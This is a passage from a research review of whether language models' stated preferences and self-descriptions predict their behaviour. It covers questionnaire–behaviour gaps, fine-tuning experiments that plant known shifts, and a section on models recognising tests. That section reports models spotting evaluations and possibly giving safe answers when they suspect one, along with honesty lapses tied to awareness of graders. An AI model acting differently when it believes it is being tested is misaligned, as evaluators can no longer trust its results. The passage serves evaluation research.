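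| Letters read per session, favourite room and hostile room | Free entry | Favourite room costs ten times as much | Hostile room pays ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |

Opus kept its preference throughout, but only barely when the hostile room paid more. Sonnet 4 had a stronger preference than Opus when entry was free, but lost it when there were rewards. The third model, Sonnet 3.7, read 26% of its letters in the room that matched its stated interests, about the rate expected by chance. These averages are rough, since each comes from ten sessions and the models sometimes got stuck in loops or misunderstood the coins.

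### Questionnaires that predict little

Models' self-descriptions have predicted their behavior less well than their choices have. Earlier studies mostly used human personality tests, which may have failed only because human traits don't suit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* avoided this problem by using 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item thirty times, and the answers formed five consistent traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models then replied to twenty ordinary user prompts, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same traits.

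Across the five traits, the average correlation between a model's self-description and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but models that called themselves verbose wrote hardly any more words than the others.

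Noisy ratings could hide a real link, and there is a formula for how much:

highest correlation to expect = √(reliability of the scale × reliability of the behavioural measure).

The reliability of people's ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so correlations could have reached about 0.55 to 0.78. Noise in the ratings therefore can't explain an average correlation of 0.09. But with only 25 models, the result for any single trait is uncertain. For example, the interval for guardedness runs from −0.49 to 0.16.

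The choice of judge also mattered. On responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference is only just significant, but it is a good reason not to validate a language model's answers solely with ratings from other language models.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with established scales of sexism, racism and morality. It compared 17 models' scores with their behaviour in realistic tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to American cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

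The scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. For example, sexism and racism correlated at 0.47. But the scores correlated only weakly or negatively with behaviour, and the correlations for sexism and racism were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet its letters for women emphasised warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can count against female candidates. This comparison covered only 16 models because one other could not follow the task instructions. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest link but probably not a strong one.

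### What a gap can mean

A gap between scale and behaviour has several possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

The scale may not measure what its name suggests. This is the most likely explanation for the results on sexism and racism, because a blunt statement about women can trigger a trained caution that a request for a reference letter does not. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found a broader problem in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, and a single component explained 47.1% of the variation in scores, although the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy and emotion regulation. The component partly reflected how readily a model claims to have inner experiences, and partly its tendency to give socially desirable answers. In the 25-model study, the models' rankings on direct statements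 were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same tendencies.

The behavioural task may instead be too insensitive to detect the shift. This could explain why Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks, but it doesn't explain the result of the writing competition, where the same judges detected the appeals for effort.

A third possibility is that choosing between outcomes and working towards them are separate tendencies. The competition supports this reading best, because the utilities predicted new choices very well but hardly predicted quality at all. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar separation, with models giving more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off questions than in strategic games.

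Some gaps arise because the two measures test different things. *Alignment Revisited* asked a model whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then told it to choose a partner as a fictional character. A model can answer that people put looks first and still pick the richer candidate without contradicting itself.

A model's answers predict its behaviour better when the questions are about that specific behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked eleven models about their intentions and attitudes towards specific behaviours, such as how carefully they would turn over cards in a risky game. When the task followed in the same conversation, the answers correlated with risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy at 0.40 on average. Scores for broad personality traits did not predict these behaviours.

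But in that design the model can see its earlier answers and may stay consistent with them. When the questions and the task came in separate conversations, the link held for honesty but broke down for sycophancy. The models' sycophancy was itself not consistent from one conversation to another, so no scale could have predicted it. A study of side effects should therefore measure choices and behaviour in separate conversations, after first checking that the behaviour is repeatable.

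This evidence doesn't settle what happens after fine-tuning, because most of these correlations compare different models or different options within one model. Self-reported caution could rise in any model that training makes more cautious, yet fail to rank 25 models correctly because each may use the rating scale differently. Conversely, a scale that ranks models correctly could respond to fine-tuning that changes only how a model describes itself.

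### When a model recognises the test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, and fine-tuning could change how often they suspect a test or how they respond when they do. In a hypothetical example, a model chooses proofreading 60% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 20% of prompts before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, its overall rate rises from 52% to 57%. That rise looks like a shift in preference, but users whose prompts never trigger the suspicion would see no change.

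Betley and colleagues report that recent model cards for Claude describe high overall honesty and faithfulness, with exceptions related to the models' awareness of graders and evaluations. The researchers still found violations of both honesty and faithfulness in the same models on most of their new tests. A good result on a developer's usual tests therefore may not hold in a setting those tests don't cover.

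The content of a prompt can also lead a model to think it is being tested. In pilot sessions run by Tagliabue and Dung, Claude Opus 4 often suggested that the rooms were a test of its reasoning or ethics. It stopped doing so in the main experiment, and they suspect that the pilot letters had challenged its values too directly.

Wang and colleagues argue that their results are less vulnerable than most to the model recognizing a test, because few of their choices have an obviously right answer and the model has to do the work either way. This is convincing for a choice between proofreading and translation, but less so for questions with unwelcome answers, where a model that suspects a test might well give a safe answer.

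To check for this in the invented case, the researcher can give the original, treated and control models the same choices both as a bare "A or B" prompt and within a realistic user request. A shift that appears only with the bare prompt may come from recognition or from some other effect of the format. To help separate these explanations, the researcher can ask the models in fresh conversations whether each prompt looks like a test. Recognition becomes more likely if the treated model answers yes more often than the control. The models' written reasoning may also help, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it there.

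### Planting a known shift

The most direct way to find out whether a small shift reaches behaviour is to create one on purpose.

The researcher should choose the behavioural measure before seeing any results, because trying several raises the risk of a false alarm. In the invented case, a user could paste in a report, ask for proofreading and a summary, and tell the model to start with whichever it likes. The measure is the share of conversations in which the model starts with proofreading. It needs no judge, lets the model's preference affect the result, and resembles ordinary use. If the original model splits about evenly, detecting a five-point change takes about 1,560 answers per model, as before. Half the conversations should mention the summary first. The researcher should run both this test and the forced-choice one on all the treated and control models.

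Next, the researcher needs models with a planted shift of about 0.2 logits. The appeals for effort in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* served a similar purpose, but they had large effects, and a measure that detects a large effect can still miss a small one. Two kinds of planted model are useful:

- **Planted in choices.** The researcher takes the original model's choice rates on a set of pairs, adds 0.2 logits in favour of proofreading, draws new choices at those rates, and fine-tunes a copy on them.
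- **Planted in behaviour.** The researcher fine-tunes another copy on ordinary conversations in which the assistant starts with proofreading 55% of the time.

Training won't produce exactly the intended shift, so each kind of training needs several runs and a check on pairs or conversations that were not in the training data. One test of the analysis requires no training. On pairs where the original model chooses "proofreading" 50% of the time, replacing a random tenth of its answers with "proofreading" raises that share to 55%, and the analysis should recover that change.

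The planted models help explain a gap in the treated model. In the table, each planted shift is assumed to have succeeded on the measure used to plant it.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The choice-trained model changes on the scale but not in behaviour | The scale can move without affecting behaviour |
| The behaviour-trained model changes in behaviour but not on the scale | The scale misses some real changes |
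| Both planted models change on both measures, but the treated model changes only on the scale | The treated model's shift is probably confined to forced choices |
| Both planted models and the treated model change on both measures | The shift probably reaches behaviour |

If the behaviour-trained model's behaviour doesn't detectably change, either the training failed or the measure is too insensitive. Either way, we can't yet draw any conclusion from the study about the treated model's behaviour.

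The last step is to vary the training dose, for example by including the praise for careful editing in none, a third, two-thirds or all of the conversations. If the scale measures something that guides behaviour, scale scores and the behaviour should rise together. Three doses would come out in the right order by chance one time in six, and four doses one time in 24. But the training data could also raise each one separately. A stricter test compares runs at the same dose, where the runs that shifted most on the scale should also have shifted most in behaviour. With eight runs, that correlation has to be at least 0.71 to be significant, and noise in either measure makes this harder to reach.

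The most useful result is the ratio of the shift in behavior to the shift on the measured scale. If the scale moves by 0.2 logits and the log-odds of starting with proofreading also move by 0.2, the ratio is 1 and the whole shift carries over. With 1,560 conversations per model, the ratio for a shift this size has a margin of error of about ±0.7, even if the scale is exact and training runs don't vary. That is too wide to tell a full effect from half of one. A dose strong enough to produce a shift of 0.6 logits would cut the margin to about ±0.24. The researcher can measure the ratio at high doses and use lower doses to check that it stays roughly constant, since a ratio that holds only for large shifts is little evidence about a shift of 0.2.
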